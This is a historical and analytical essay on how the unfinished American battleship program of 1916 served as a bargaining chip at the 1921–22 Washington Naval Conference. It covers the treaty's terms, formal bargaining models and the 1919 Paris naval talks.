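# Building programs as bargaining chips in the Washington Naval Conference

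## The naval rivalry of 1919–1921 and the treaty that ended it

The Washington Naval Conference met from 12 November 1921 to 6 February 1922. Nine governments sent delegates, but the bargaining over warships was mainly between the United States, Britain and Japan. These three had fought Germany together in the First World War, but by 1921 each had ordered or begun large new warships with at least one of the others in mind. On the last day of the conference, they signed the Five-Power Treaty with France and Italy. The treaty ended the American, British and Japanese battleship programs. The United States gave up the most unfinished ships because it had far more under construction than any other country.

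### Capital ships, tonnage and the effect of Jutland

The treaty dealt mainly with capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the core of a fleet. A battleship combined the heaviest guns with the thickest armor, while a battlecruiser carried guns of similar size but gave up some armor for speed. The *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States, the State Department's published record, defines a future capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun with a calibre above 8 inches. The capital ships under construction in 1921 displaced far more than 10,000 tons.

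Most admirals expected the fleet with the stronger line of capital ships to win a naval war. *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), a collection of historians' essays, quotes the deputy chief of the British naval staff, Osmond Brock: "give the Americans capital ships and give us none, America will defeat Great Britain." The First World War had raised some doubts about this. German submarines had done more damage to British trade than German battleships had, and an American air officer, Billy Mitchell, was insisting that bombers could sink any ship. Governments still compared navies by counting capital ships.

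The negotiators compared fleets by displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. A heavier ship could carry more guns, armor and machinery, so total tonnage was a rough measure of fighting power. Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, defended this measure when he opened the conference. He said his naval experts considered capital-ship tonnage a fair guide to the relative strength of navies, since smaller vessels should be in some reasonable proportion to it (Harding and Hughes, 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, the Senate's print of the opening speeches). The treaty later specified that a ship be weighed fully manned and equipped for sea, with ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers.

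Tonnage was an obviously weak measure because it ignored a ship's age. A ton of a ship finished in 1910 counted the same as a ton of one finished in 1921, and the battle of Jutland had made the difference between them look very large. Three British battlecruisers blew up under German shellfire when the two fleets met there in the North Sea on 31 May and 1 June 1916. Shells fired at long range came down steeply onto thinly armored decks. Naval architects responded with thicker decks and better protection for magazines, and they were also moving to 16-inch guns, all of which added weight. The older American battleships that Hughes offered to scrap averaged about 15,000 tons, and the new ones then under construction averaged about 41,000. The Auckland Star (1921) listed the largest American battleships in service that July at 32,300 tons and six of those under construction at 43,000.

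Contemporaries therefore began to sort fleets into ships designed before Jutland and ships designed after it, and on that count the British lead disappeared. In November 1921 a New Zealand newspaper, now in the digital archive Papers Past, reprinted a forecast that in 1924 the United States would have eighteen post-Jutland capital ships and Britain one, the battlecruiser Hood. The Hood was a doubtful case because her builders had revised an older design, and a 1923 article in Papers Past called her only partially post-Jutland. The forecast assumed that by 1924 the Americans would finish every ship they had started, and it left out any new British ships, which could hardly have been ready by then.

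### The three fleets in 1921

The plan Hughes presented to the conference listed the ships each navy would keep, the older ones it would scrap and the new ones it would abandon. Together, these lists show the state of each navy and its building program in November 1921.

| Navy | Capital ships in service | Building or on order | Planned, not begun | Tonnage building or on order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
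| United States | 33 | 15 | 0 | 618,000 |
| Britain | up to 41 | 4 | 0 | 172,000 |
| Japan | 20 | 7 | 8 | nearly 290,000 |

The first column overstates the strength of all three navies because it includes ships too old to fight in a line of battle. The British figure is also an upper limit, since some of the 19 older ships on Hughes's list had already gone for scrap. The second column mixes ships at very different stages of completion. Two of the American ships were afloat, and the other thirteen were still on the ways. Britain's four were battlecruisers that the Admiralty had ordered only in late October, about two weeks before the conference, according to Osprey Publishing's *Super-Battleships of World War I*. The Admiralty also had battleships in design, which Hughes did not count. Japanese yards had assembled material for two of Japan's seven ships but had not laid their keels. Hughes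 also included the battleship Mutsu in the seven, although the Japanese regarded her as finished.

### From the American program to Harding's invitation

The American ships came almost entirely from one act of Congress. In August 1916, with Europe at war and both Germany and Britain interfering with American shipping, Congress authorized ten battleships and six battlecruisers. President Woodrow Wilson wanted a navy equal to the strongest in the world. By November 1921 the yards had completed one of the sixteen, the battleship Maryland, and were working on the rest. Wilson's successor, Warren Harding, at first seemed set on finishing them. In December 1920, a month after his election, he called for "a big navy and a big merchant marine", according to Goldstein and Maurer.

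Japan's naval leaders had treated the United States as a likely enemy since 1907, and they wanted a fleet that could defeat an American advance across the Pacific. Their eight-eight program called for a first-line force of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, which the Japanese parliament agreed in 1920 to fund. Meanwhile, the American Plan Orange called for the battle fleet to cross the Pacific and defeat the Japanese navy, and American planners thought this required considerably more ships than Japan had. The two navies therefore could not both have the strength they thought they needed.

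At the end of the war, by contrast, Britain canceled three sister ships of the Hood that were under construction and ordered no replacements. Admiral John Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at Jutland, recommended twelve new capital ships in 1919 to keep level with the Americans. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, did not take his advice, partly because of the cost. He and his ambassador in Washington, Lord Grey, also hoped that the Americans would follow Britain's example and slow down.

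Lloyd George sought a naval agreement with Wilson at the Paris Peace Conference in the spring of 1919, and Grey tried again in Washington later that year, but both attempts failed. Work on the American 1916 program continued while the British yards stood idle. During the winter of 1920–21, the cabinet reluctantly concluded that Britain would have to build again if no agreement came, a decision that led to the four battlecruisers of October 1921. British restraint alone had not stopped the American program in two years, though two years may have been too short a test.

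Britain's second worry was its alliance with Japan. It had relied on the alliance since 1902 to protect its interests in East Asia, and the agreement was now due for renewal. Many Americans disliked the alliance because it tied the world's largest navy to the one American planners expected to fight. The prime ministers of the British Empire argued over the alliance when they met in London in June and July 1921, so Britain faced decisions on both the alliance and the naval race that summer.

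Senator William Borah of Idaho, a Republican, had been trying to cut naval appropriations and had introduced a resolution directing the president to call a conference on naval arms. According to a 2010 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, President Harding resisted, wavered as support for disarmament grew, and finally gave in to a modified version that both houses passed. On 8 July 1921 the State Department informally asked Britain, France, Italy and Japan whether they would attend. Britain accepted orally two days later, and the American ambassador in London relayed its formal confirmation by telegram on 15 July (Harvey, 1921, *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey) to the Secretary of State*).

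Harding issued the formal invitation on 11 August. In the text released by the White House (1921), he argued mainly on economic grounds. He wrote that productive labor was "staggering under an economic burden too heavy to be borne" and that most of this burden came from rivalry in armaments. He saw no reason to expect the spending to stop unless the powers chiefly concerned reached an agreement. The invitation also put Pacific and Far Eastern problems on the agenda, which brought the British alliance with Japan into the same talks.

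### The terms of the Five-Power Treaty

Hughes opened the conference on 12 November with a detailed proposal to scrap ships, including American ones, which became a treaty after about ninety days of negotiation. Its central clause committed the signatories to abandon their capital-ship programs. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States lists the ships each navy could keep. The United States kept 18 and could finish two of the fifteen it had under construction if it scrapped two older ships. Britain kept 22 and could build two new ones, but then had to give up four. Japan kept ten, including the Mutsu.

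Navies had to give up nearly all their other ships. Within six months after the treaty came into force, a navy had to strip each condemned ship of its guns, ammunition and fighting equipment, and within eighteen months it had to sink the ship, break it up or turn it into a target. The one sizable exception was that each power could convert two of the hulls into aircraft carriers.

For the long term, the treaty capped the total tonnage of capital ships that each power could build as replacements. The limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The limits for the three main powers form the 5:5:3 ratio for which the treaty is usually remembered. The fleets were to reach this ratio over time. In 1922 Britain kept 580,450 tons of capital ships and the United States kept 500,650, so the Royal Navy remained about 16 percent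 larger at first, though largely in older ships.

The powers also agreed to a building holiday, under which no one could lay down a capital ship for ten years from 12 November 1921, except for Britain's two new ships and a few that France and Italy could start from 1927. After that, a navy could replace a ship only once it was twenty years old. No new capital ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches, the calibre of the newest American and Japanese battleships. The weight limit was the stricter of the two, because the Hood displaced 41,200 tons and the largest ships being built in 1921 were heavier still. Even after the holiday ended, no signatory could go back to those designs.

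A further article froze fortifications and naval bases across much of the western Pacific. The United States could not strengthen its bases in the Philippines, Guam or the Aleutian Islands, though Hawaii was exempt. Britain accepted the same rule for Hong Kong and its island possessions east of 110 degrees east longitude, which left out Singapore. Japan accepted it for Formosa (now Taiwan), the Pescadores, and the Kurile, Bonin and Ryukyu islands, including Amami-Oshima. The rule banned new fortifications, larger repair facilities and stronger coast defenses, but allowed the ordinary replacement of worn-out equipment. Japan consented to the smaller share of ships in return for this freeze, because an American fleet that crossed the Pacific without prepared bases at the far end would arrive weaker.

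The treaty placed only light restrictions on smaller warships. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many cruisers or submarines a navy could build. Aircraft carriers had their own tonnage ceilings, in the same 5:5:3 proportion for the three main powers. The treaty took effect on 17 August 1923 and was to run until at least the end of 1936. Two companion agreements covered the rest of the agenda. The Four-Power Treaty, between the United States, Britain, Japan and France, replaced the alliance between Britain and Japan, and the Nine-Power Treaty dealt with China.

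### Whether the American program produced the agreement

In August 1921, three months before the conference opened, *The President's Formal Call* (1921), in New Zealand's Evening Post, offered one reason it might succeed. It argued that Harding's appeal carried unique weight because his country was leading the race and could best afford to continue it. On this view, the unfinished ships were a bargaining chip, something a government builds at least partly to trade for a concession. Britain and Japan accepted limits because they expected to fall behind without them, and the Americans could ask for those limits because they had ships to trade.

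The other account begins with the strain that Harding described. All three governments faced economic trouble after the war, and the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* describes domestic pressures that pushed each of them toward reductions. The political scientist Bruce Berkowitz, whose argument Goldstein and Maurer discuss, went further and held that domestic politics would have limited battleship building even without a formal agreement, so the treaty may have been irrelevant. In the same volume, Maurer rejects this as too deterministic. He points out that the 1919 talks had failed and that, at the start of 1921, many observers thought the three countries were on the verge of a major building race.

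It is unclear whether the American program caused the agreement or whether the agreement only recorded what three governments short of money and votes were about to do anyway. The answer depends on what Congress, the British cabinet and the Japanese parliament would have funded if the talks had broken down. Harding's statement that spending would not stop without an agreement does not settle the question, because he was making the case for his own conference.

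## How an unfinished weapons program can buy a limit on weapons

A weapons program can serve as a bargaining chip even if the state began it for an ordinary military purpose, as long as the state now funds or keeps it partly to trade it away. Congress ordered the American ships in 1916 to strengthen the navy, but they could still become a bargaining chip five years later. A half-built battleship cannot fight, so a rival that makes concessions to have it scrapped does so because of what it expects the builder to do with the ship if the talks fail.

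### What each side has to prefer

A rival that refuses a limit takes a risk. The builder may finish the program and leave the rival weaker, or it may drop the program, in which case the rival escapes both the ships and the limit. The rival does better to accept when

p × H > L

Here p is the program's credibility, meaning the chance that the builder finishes it if there is no deal. H is the harm the finished program would do the rival, and L is the harm the limit would do the rival, such as the loss of ships it wanted to build. The product p × H gives the builder its leverage, which is its ability to win better terms because the rival expects to be worse off without an agreement. It also caps those terms, because the rival will refuse any limit for which L is greater than p × H.

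The same reasoning appears in the current American debate about nuclear weapons. In *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*, Cooper (2025), a former Pentagon arms-control official, argues that Russia and China have no good reason to negotiate limits with the United States while they are the only ones racing. This is in effect an argument that p × H is too small.

The builder has a choice to make as well. Let V be what the finished program is worth to it, R the cost still to pay, and D the value of the concessions it would get in a deal. If the talks fail, the builder gains by finishing only when V is greater than R. If the rival offers a deal, the builder gains by accepting only when D is greater than V − R. A program therefore works as a chip, with both sides fully informed, only while

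0 < V − R < D

The builder must want to finish the program, but it must want the deal more.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a ship costs 40 in total and is worth 30 to its owner when complete. A deal is worth 15 to the owner. That figure counts only the rival's concessions, because the comparison between finishing the ship and taking the deal already includes the money saved by stopping work.

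| Share built | Already spent | Still to pay | Gain from finishing | Best course without a deal | Best course if a deal is on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 36 | −6 | Stop | Take the deal |
| 30% | 12 | 28 | 2 | Finish | Take the deal |
| 50% | 20 | 20 | 10 | Finish | Take the deal |
| 70% | 28 | 12 | 18 | Finish | Finish |

Once the yard has built more than 25 percent of the ship, finishing it is worthwhile even without a deal, because the remaining cost is below 30. Giving the ship up for the deal is worthwhile only while the yard has built less than 62.5 percent. After that, the owner can finish the ship for less than 15, for a net gain of more than 15. Between 25 and 62.5 percent, the owner would finish the ship if there were no deal but would rather give it up for one, so both the threat to finish and the offer to stop are credible.

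Money already spent does not appear in either condition because the owner cannot recover it by finishing or by stopping. It matters only because it has reduced the remaining cost. An owner who has spent 20 on a ship that costs 40 has a stronger threat to finish than one who has spent 4, because the first needs 20 more and the second needs 36. If the first 20 had been wasted and left the ship no nearer completion, the threat would be no stronger. Scrap value and cancellation fees do count, since they depend on whether the owner finishes or stops. A government that must compensate its shipyards for stopping finds it relatively cheaper to continue.

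The ship in this example costs 40 and is worth 30, so a government that wanted only the ship would lose by building it. It could still gain by starting the ship if it spent a little over 10 and then traded it for a deal worth 15. If it waited until it had spent 20, the deal would still be its best choice, but it would have done better never to start. A government that builds in order to bargain therefore does better to trade early, as long as the rival already believes the threat.

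In practice, the rival does not know what the ship is worth to its owner. Suppose it thinks any value between 20 and 40 is equally likely, that the finished ship would leave it 20 worse off in lost security, and that the limit would leave it 8 worse off. It will accept the limit once it thinks the chance of completion is above 40 percent. With a tenth of the ship built, the remaining cost is 36, and the rival sees a 20 percent chance that the owner values the ship enough to finish it. With half built, the remaining cost is 20 and completion looks certain. The rival's estimate passes 40 percent when the yard has built a fifth of the ship. This happens slightly before the owner would actually choose to finish it, so a bluff would briefly succeed.

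### Models of arming and bargaining

Political scientists have formally studied parts of this mechanism, including bargaining through actions. Downs and Rocke (1987), in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, define tacit bargaining as an attempt to change another state's policy through behavior rather than diplomatic exchange. They call it bargaining, not coercion, because the outcome needs some voluntary action from both sides. In their account, an arms race requires only that each state prefer a race to cutting its own arms alone. Britain's conduct after the war fits this condition, since it stopped building in 1919 and resumed ordering ships when the Americans did not follow.

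Downs and Rocke simulated such a race. Each state had a best rate of building that did not depend on what the other did, and the cost of an increase in arms rose with its square, to reflect the strain on industry and politics. Both states began at their best rates, and one could then make a cooperative gesture by cutting. Some simulated rivals matched the other side's last move, some kept building regardless, and cautious ones answered a cut with a smaller cut. A state could also build faster than its own best rate to punish a rival, which comes close to building a bargaining chip. The main danger was misreading, and Downs and Rocke remarked that a larger bias than they assumed would make tacit bargaining almost impossible. In an earlier article, *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson compared tacit bargaining with unilateral action and formal negotiation. They counted deliberate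 misrepresentation and poor intelligence among the complications of all three.

Building warships sends an ambiguous message, because rivals cannot tell whether a government wants to keep the ships or trade them for something else. Hughes reduced that ambiguity at Washington by publicly naming the American ships he would scrap and what he wanted in return.

*Arms races and arms control* (Kydd, 2000) models the hawk's view, in which states arm to gain or resist concessions and a race need not lead to war. Arlt describes the model's steps in a thesis comparing several models of arms races. Two states with strictly opposed interests dispute something they can divide in any proportion. One state makes an offer, both states arm, the first state makes another offer, and then either may attack. Spending on arms improves a state's chances in war, and so its bargaining position, but leaves it less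 to consume.

When both states know everything about each other, they do not race. They can work out what division a race would produce, so they agree on it at the start and keep only enough arms to deter each other. A richer state can get a concession at the start because its rival knows the richer state could win a race. If the rival does not know whether the first state is rich or poor, that state will demand a concession either way. A skeptical rival refuses, and a race follows. A rich state then arms heavily and gets its concession in the second round of bargaining, while a poor one arms only enough to keep what it has. A trusting rival concedes at once, which avoids the race but lets a poor state bluff.

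In Kydd's model, a state can win concessions without having started a single ship, as long as its rival believes it could afford to build. Applied to 1921, the model implies that American wealth mattered at least as much as the unfinished ships. The ships helped by lowering the remaining cost of the program and by giving Britain and Japan some evidence of what Congress would fund. Kydd also supports the common criticism that arms control is hardest to achieve when states need it most.

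The model is an imperfect guide to the Washington conference for two reasons. First, its states bargain over the thing in dispute, while the delegates in 1921 bargained mainly over weapons. Second, it allows only one round of arming, a restriction that Fearon points out in several models of this type in a paper on arming over many periods. Battleships took years to build, and governments could reconsider them at every annual budget, so a rival could wait a year to see whether the ships were funded.

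Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, start from the opposite puzzle. Arming is expensive, so two states should usually be able to find a deal that leaves both better off, yet they rarely do. In the model, one state may arm in secret and the other may respond by arming or going to war. A deal without inspections can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. Cheating costs k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. A state that succeeds gains G more than it would get if caught and punished. The left side is the most a cheating state can lose. S is the total benefit the deal creates for the two states, τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and δ discounts the future. A deal becomes easier as detection improves and harder as cheating becomes quicker or more valuable.

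A state needs inspectors when it cannot detect cheating well enough through its own spies and newspapers. But inspectors may also learn where the other side is weak, so the other side may refuse them. Coe and Vaynman conclude that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side often reveals too much for the other to accept.

Capital ships were hard to hide because they were huge, took years to build and usually stood in the open. A British official wrote in 1921 that the Admiralty would soon hear of any new battleship from one source or another, and the French made a similar argument. Small excesses of tonnage could escape notice, but the Admiralty considered them marginal. The Washington treaty therefore needed no inspectors. The powers reached no agreement on armies and air forces, which were harder to limit because a country could turn civilian men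 and factories to military use.

This explains which weapons the powers could limit better than it explains why they agreed when they did. Battleships were as easy to see in 1919, when Lloyd George's talks with Wilson failed, as in 1921. Coe and Vaynman also note that their results do not depend on how the two states divide the benefit of a deal, so the theory does not explain the 5:5:3 ratio. Most important for the Washington Conference, they assume that the state would arm without a deal. They set aside the case in which it would not, because then nobody needs an agreement. Those who believe the powers were mutually exhausted think this was the situation in 1921.

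Even when a deal would benefit everyone, the parties may hold out for better terms. Fearon argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states find an agreement easier to enforce when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, but that the same expectation gives them more reason to hold out for a better share. The Five-Power Treaty was to last until at least the end of 1936, so each navy had reason to bargain hard over its ratio.

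### Three objections

The rival may respond to a building program with one of its own. In the example, if the rival can build ships that cut the harm from 20 to 10, it will accept the limit only when it thinks the builder is more than 80 percent likely to finish. But the cost of the rival's ships is part of the harm it suffers. A response therefore weakens the builder's position only if the rival can afford it easily, and Kydd's model depends on this condition. A response may also leave both sides with ships to trade, as Britain had after it ordered four battlecruisers in October 1921.

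A rival may respond more dangerously when it is unsure of the builder's motives. Arlt describes a 1997 model by Kydd in which two states are content with things as they are, but each suspects the other of wanting more. Both build weapons, each takes the other's buildup as proof, and both attack. A builder can reduce this danger by offering to stop even as it builds. Cooper recommends combining a limited buildup with a treaty proposal and a stated aim of balance rather than dominance. He believes similar policies helped produce several Cold War treaties, though he admits that cause and effect are hard to establish.

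Meanwhile, a program gains defenders at home, among them shipyards, admirals and the legislators whose districts get the contracts. In 1982, the Christian Science Monitor's *The bargaining chip theory* printed a complaint from a writer with experience of American-Soviet negotiations that the United States had deployed all the weapons its officials had once called bargaining chips. In the worked example, suppose that such support raises the ship's value to its owner from 30 to 36. Finishing the ship is now worthwhile once 10 percent of it is built, but the deal stops being worthwhile at 47.5 percent instead of 62.5. The threat to finish becomes believable earlier, but the owner also becomes unwilling to trade earlier. Domestic support therefore partly answers the objection, but it helps only a government that can still overrule the program's defenders when the offer comes.

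The threat may also be a bluff. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* distinguishes lying about the facts, as when a buyer understates his income, from purely tactical deception. A naval program leaves little room for lying about the facts, because foreign attachés can see the hulls and read the budget debates. It is less certain whether the legislature will keep paying, and its own members may not know. Continued construction gradually turns a bluff into a real threat, because each month of work lowers the remaining cost. A bluff can also succeed if the rival is trusting enough, as in Kydd's model.

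### Four tests for the Washington case

Leverage and mutual exhaustion are easy to confuse because a shortage of money affects both sides of the rival's calculation. It makes the builder less likely to finish, which lowers p. It also makes a limit less painful for the rival, which lowers L, possibly below zero if the rival wanted an excuse to stop building. A rival short of money might therefore accept a limit under a weak threat or none. Four kinds of evidence can help separate the two explanations.

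The best evidence of whether the American program produced the agreement is what British and Japanese leaders privately believed about it. If it did, their cabinet papers and naval memoranda should show that they expected the United States to finish its ships and feared the result. If they expected Congress to stop funding the ships and signed anyway, the program had little effect. Their expectations matter more here than what Congress would actually have done, because they had to act on those expectations. Public speeches are weaker evidence, since each government had reasons to look either determined or peaceful.

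If governments were about to stop building for lack of money, they should have begun to cancel ships or refuse funds before they had a treaty. Cuts made before the American inquiry of July 1921 would be the clearest sign of this, because later cuts might only mean that a government was waiting for the conference.

If unfinished building programs shaped the treaty's terms, a state with many ships under construction, and the money to complete them, should have won a larger share of the allowed tonnage than its existing fleet alone would have given it. Negotiators had little reason to give credit for ships that nobody expected to enter service. Comparing the programs with the terms is an imperfect test because the existing fleets also affected how much harm the new ships could do.

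A last comparison is with states and types of warship for which there was no large building program to give up. If poverty alone was enough to produce limits, the same governments should have limited those ships too. If they could not, that favors leverage as the explanation, though less strongly when the ships were cheap, because a poor government had less reason to stop building them.

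## The American 1916 program: purpose, first use as a lever in 1919, and progress by 1921

Congress ordered the 16 American capital ships in the naval act of August 1916. The act also authorized 10 light cruisers, 50 destroyers and 67 submarines, and gave the Navy three years to start them. It called for $300 million in appropriations, more than double the previous year's figure (Jones 2009, *The Naval Battle of Paris*). If the yards had kept to schedule, the American fleet would have nearly matched the Royal Navy in total strength by 1921 and passed it in modern capital ships.

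Wilson wanted the ships partly because the United States, still neutral in the war, could not resist British restrictions on its trade while the Royal Navy was so much stronger. In September 1916 he told Colonel Edward House, his closest adviser, that the Americans should outbuild the British navy and "do what we please". Maurer (in Goldstein and Maurer) describes the program as useful to Wilson whichever side won. If Germany won, the new fleet could defend the Western Hemisphere. If Britain and its allies won, it would help Wilson shape the peace, including by pressing Britain to accept a League of Nations.

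Wilson's remark to House suggests that in 1916 he wanted to have the ships, not trade them, because the United States would need finished ships to do as it pleased at sea but could bargain with ships it never finished. The clear evidence that he meant to bargain with the program comes from 1918 and 1919.

### Destroyers before battleships

The United States entered the war in April 1917, when German submarines were sinking so many merchant ships that Britain seemed in danger of defeat. Battleships could do little against submarines, and the convoys needed destroyers and other small escorts, so the Wilson administration reluctantly postponed the capital ships and had the yards build escorts. That year Congress authorized another 250 destroyers and 30 submarines as a war measure.

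The British were still not satisfied. In August 1918 Eric Geddes, the minister in charge of the Admiralty, complained to the War Cabinet that the Americans were producing only eleven escorts a month while building large numbers of merchant ships. He feared that Britain would lose its lead in shipping to an ally whose convoys it was protecting. American yards were also returning to battleships by then, and Geddes wanted the United States to build destroyers instead. Besides helping the convoys, this would have freed British yards to build merchant ships.

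American shipbuilding still reflected wartime priorities two years after the armistice. The government told Parliament, in an answer recorded in Hansard as *Construction Programmes United States*, that 63 of the 300 destroyers Congress had authorized in 1916 and 1917 were still under construction in December 1920. The Americans had completed well over 200 of the others. All sixteen capital ships of the 1916 program were listed as unfinished.

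### The threat before the peace conference

In October 1918, as Germany sought an armistice, Wilson threatened Britain with naval construction. One of his published peace terms was freedom of the seas, which would have protected neutral trade in wartime and restricted Britain's use of blockade. Lloyd George rejected it. Wilson then had House tell the Allies that they could agree or see the United States build the strongest navy it could afford. House added that Britain would lose such a contest because the United States had more money and resources. Lloyd George answered that Britain would "spend her last guinea" to keep its navy superior, but he offered to leave the question to the peace conference, and Wilson agreed.

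Late that month the administration also asked Congress for a second three-year program, which would have repeated the first by adding another ten battleships and six battlecruisers. Jones calls it a larger bargaining chip for the conference. It was also a warning to American voters of how much the country might have to spend on defense if it stayed out of the League.

Wilson's private instructions show that he was willing to trade. In January 1919 he sent word from Paris that Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels should keep pressing Congress for the new program because it was "essential to our purpose here." In the same message he said he would accept a clause in the naval bill that let him postpone building contracts if the conference agreed to reduce armaments.

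### What each side demanded at Paris

The British wanted the Americans to stop building and to accept that the Royal Navy would remain the larger fleet. The US Naval History and Heritage Command's *Post-war* explains that Britain had relied on overwhelming naval superiority for centuries, and until Germany's buildup before 1914 it had aimed to be stronger than the next two navies combined. Lloyd George also had leverage, because Wilson needed British support for the League.

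The Americans were divided. Admiral William Benson, the Chief of Naval Operations, wanted a fleet equal to Britain's and intended to build the ships. His staff in Paris argued that no single power should rule the seas and warned that Britain and Japan might combine against the United States. House thought finishing the 1916 program would be enough. According to Benson's biographer Mary Klachko, whom Jones quotes, House and Wilson saw the program mainly as a diplomatic bargaining chip.

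A committee of admirals first took up the dispute indirectly, while debating what to do with the captured German fleet. The French wanted a share of the ships. Benson wanted to sink them all to keep them from strengthening any other navy. Admiral Rosslyn Wemyss, the professional head of the Royal Navy, was prepared to destroy them only as part of an agreement with the United States on new construction. By early March the committee was deadlocked. House told Lloyd George that month that a naval rivalry would leave their countries facing each other as Britain and Germany had before the war, and Lloyd George agreed.

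At the end of March, Wemyss called on Daniels at his hotel and asked why the United States was building so many ships and how far it meant to go. Benson, who joined them, demanded to know what right Wemyss had to ask. Daniels later wrote that he had to step between the two admirals. The next day Benson asked Walter Long, who had succeeded Geddes as civilian head of the Admiralty, whether Britain meant to remain supreme at sea whatever the risk. Long said that was about right. Benson replied that such a policy would mean war between the two countries, and Daniels supported him.

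Wilson then told Daniels to deal with Lloyd George directly instead of leaving the matter to naval officers. Over breakfast on 1 April, Lloyd George said that the Americans should stop work on their cruisers and battleships if they really believed in the League. Daniels replied that the United States could not limit its program before the League existed. Their talks also reached a deadlock. On 6 April Wilson prepared to leave the conference. Jones suspects that this was a negotiating ploy, but Wilson was also arguing with the French over the Rhineland, so his threat may not have been aimed mainly at the British.

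### The exchange of April 1919

Lloyd George refused to support an amendment to the League's covenant that recognized the Monroe Doctrine, the American claim to keep European powers out of the Western Hemisphere, unless he got a naval agreement. Lord Robert Cecil, who handled the League negotiations for Britain, broke the deadlock with House. After failing to change Lloyd George's mind, Cecil wrote to House on 8 April. He asked whether the United States could abandon or modify its new program once the peace treaty was signed, and suggested that the two governments consult each year about their navies.

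House replied the next day, with Wilson's approval, that the United States could not change the 1916 program but would readily abandon the 1918 one, which Congress had not authorized. Lloyd George still wanted a formal limit, but on 10 April he settled for further assurances that Wilson did not intend to enter a naval competition with Britain and that, until the two countries reached a naval agreement, the United States would postpone any ships of the 1916 program it had not yet laid down. In return, Britain supported Wilson's League.

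The last assurance covered at least thirteen of the program's sixteen capital ships, which had not been laid down by April 1919: the battleship Washington, the six battleships of the South Dakota class and all six battlecruisers. The Navy laid down the Washington on 30 June 1919. On 8 July Congress removed the 1916 act's deadline for starting ships, which the Navy had missed because of its wartime work, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Race* (1938). Work on the other twelve began between January 1920 and June 1921, still without a naval agreement. The promise to wait therefore did little to slow the program.

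The Paris talks produced no naval limit partly because the two sides could not agree on the relative size of their fleets. Lloyd George insisted on British superiority, while Benson and Daniels wanted equality. A compromise would have required Wilson to overrule his admirals or Lloyd George to give up a policy that had strong popular support. Wilson also traded the second program for British help with the League, and once he had that help, he had less reason to press for a limit on ships.

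The threat was weak. In February 1919 the Admiralty advised the War Cabinet that any American program for naval supremacy was certainly a bluff, noting that the Republicans, who were hostile to the building program, controlled Congress. It also warned that clumsy British pressure might anger Americans into carrying the program through. Jones likewise argues that the threat lost its credibility once it became clear that the Senate would not approve the 1918 program. Congress would probably have refused Wilson the ships he gave up.

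Historians have found little sign that the threat helped Wilson. Seth Tillman, in his study of British and American relations at Paris, saw no evidence that it changed Britain's basic position. Jones goes further and considers it counterproductive. Britain was the European power most sympathetic to Wilson's aims, so he could have had its support for most of them without a naval quarrel. In Jones's account, American construction gave Lloyd George a reason to withhold his support for the League, and Wilson then had to promise restraint to get it back. This argument is persuasive about the League, but it is weaker evidence on whether unfinished ships could be traded for a naval limit, because in 1919 Wilson used his main threat to seek support for the League instead.

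### Lord Grey's mission

Lloyd George tried again to reach an agreement in the second half of 1919 through Lord Grey, his ambassador in Washington and a former foreign secretary. In late November Grey was still advising Lloyd George to keep British naval budgets moderate as an example to the Americans. No agreement followed, and Grey stayed in Washington only briefly.

Grey had little to offer in exchange for American cuts because Britain had already stopped building capital ships. Britain could only threaten to start again, and Lloyd George was trying to avoid the expense. Grey's failure fits the view that restraint gives a rival little reason to accept a limit. But it is weak evidence, because Wilson's quarrels with the Allies may have contributed as much as shipbuilding did to the two failed negotiations that year.

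### How much the yards had built

By the time Hughes opened the Washington Conference, construction was under way, but progress varied widely between ships. He told the delegates that the United States had spent more than $330 million on the unfinished ships and that some were between 60 and over 80 percent complete. This was accurate, but only three of the fifteen were that far along, the battleships Colorado, Washington and West Virginia.

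Work on the Washington stopped on 8 February 1922, two days after the delegates signed the treaty, when she was 75.9 percent complete (Cressman, 2016, *Washington (Battleship No. 47)*). *U.S.A. Battleship*, an Australian and N.Z. Cable Association report sent from the American capital in March, said the West Virginia was 80 percent complete when the Navy received orders to finish her under the treaty. If both figures are right, the ship that Hughes described in November as more than 80 percent complete must have been the Colorado.

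The other battleships were much less advanced. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS South Dakota (BB 49)* lists the South Dakota as 38.5 percent complete when work stopped and the Massachusetts, laid down more than a year later, as about 11 percent complete. The rest of the class fell between them. The battlecruiser United States was 12.1 percent complete.

The table's February column gives the state of each ship when the program halted. The November figures for the Washington, South Dakota, Massachusetts and United States were calculated by assuming that each ship advanced at its own average pace from the day its keel was laid. The ranges for the other ships follow from Maurer's calculation, based on the *Navy Yearbook* for 1920–21, of which ships would have been more than half complete after another year of work.

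| Ship | Type | 12 November 1921, estimate | 8 February 1922 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Battleship | Complete | Complete |
| Colorado | Battleship | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| West Virginia | Battleship | 60–80% | About 80%, as reported in March |
| Washington | Battleship | About 69% | 75.9% |
| South Dakota | Battleship | About 34% | 38.5% |
| Indiana, Montana, North Carolina, Iowa | Battleships | About 20–34% each | About 25–38% each |
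| Massachusetts | Battleship | About 8% | About 11% |
| United States | Battlecruiser | About 10% | 12.1% |
| Lexington, Saratoga, Constellation, Constitution, Ranger | Battlecruisers | Two above about 20%, three below 30% | Two above about 25%, three below about 30% |

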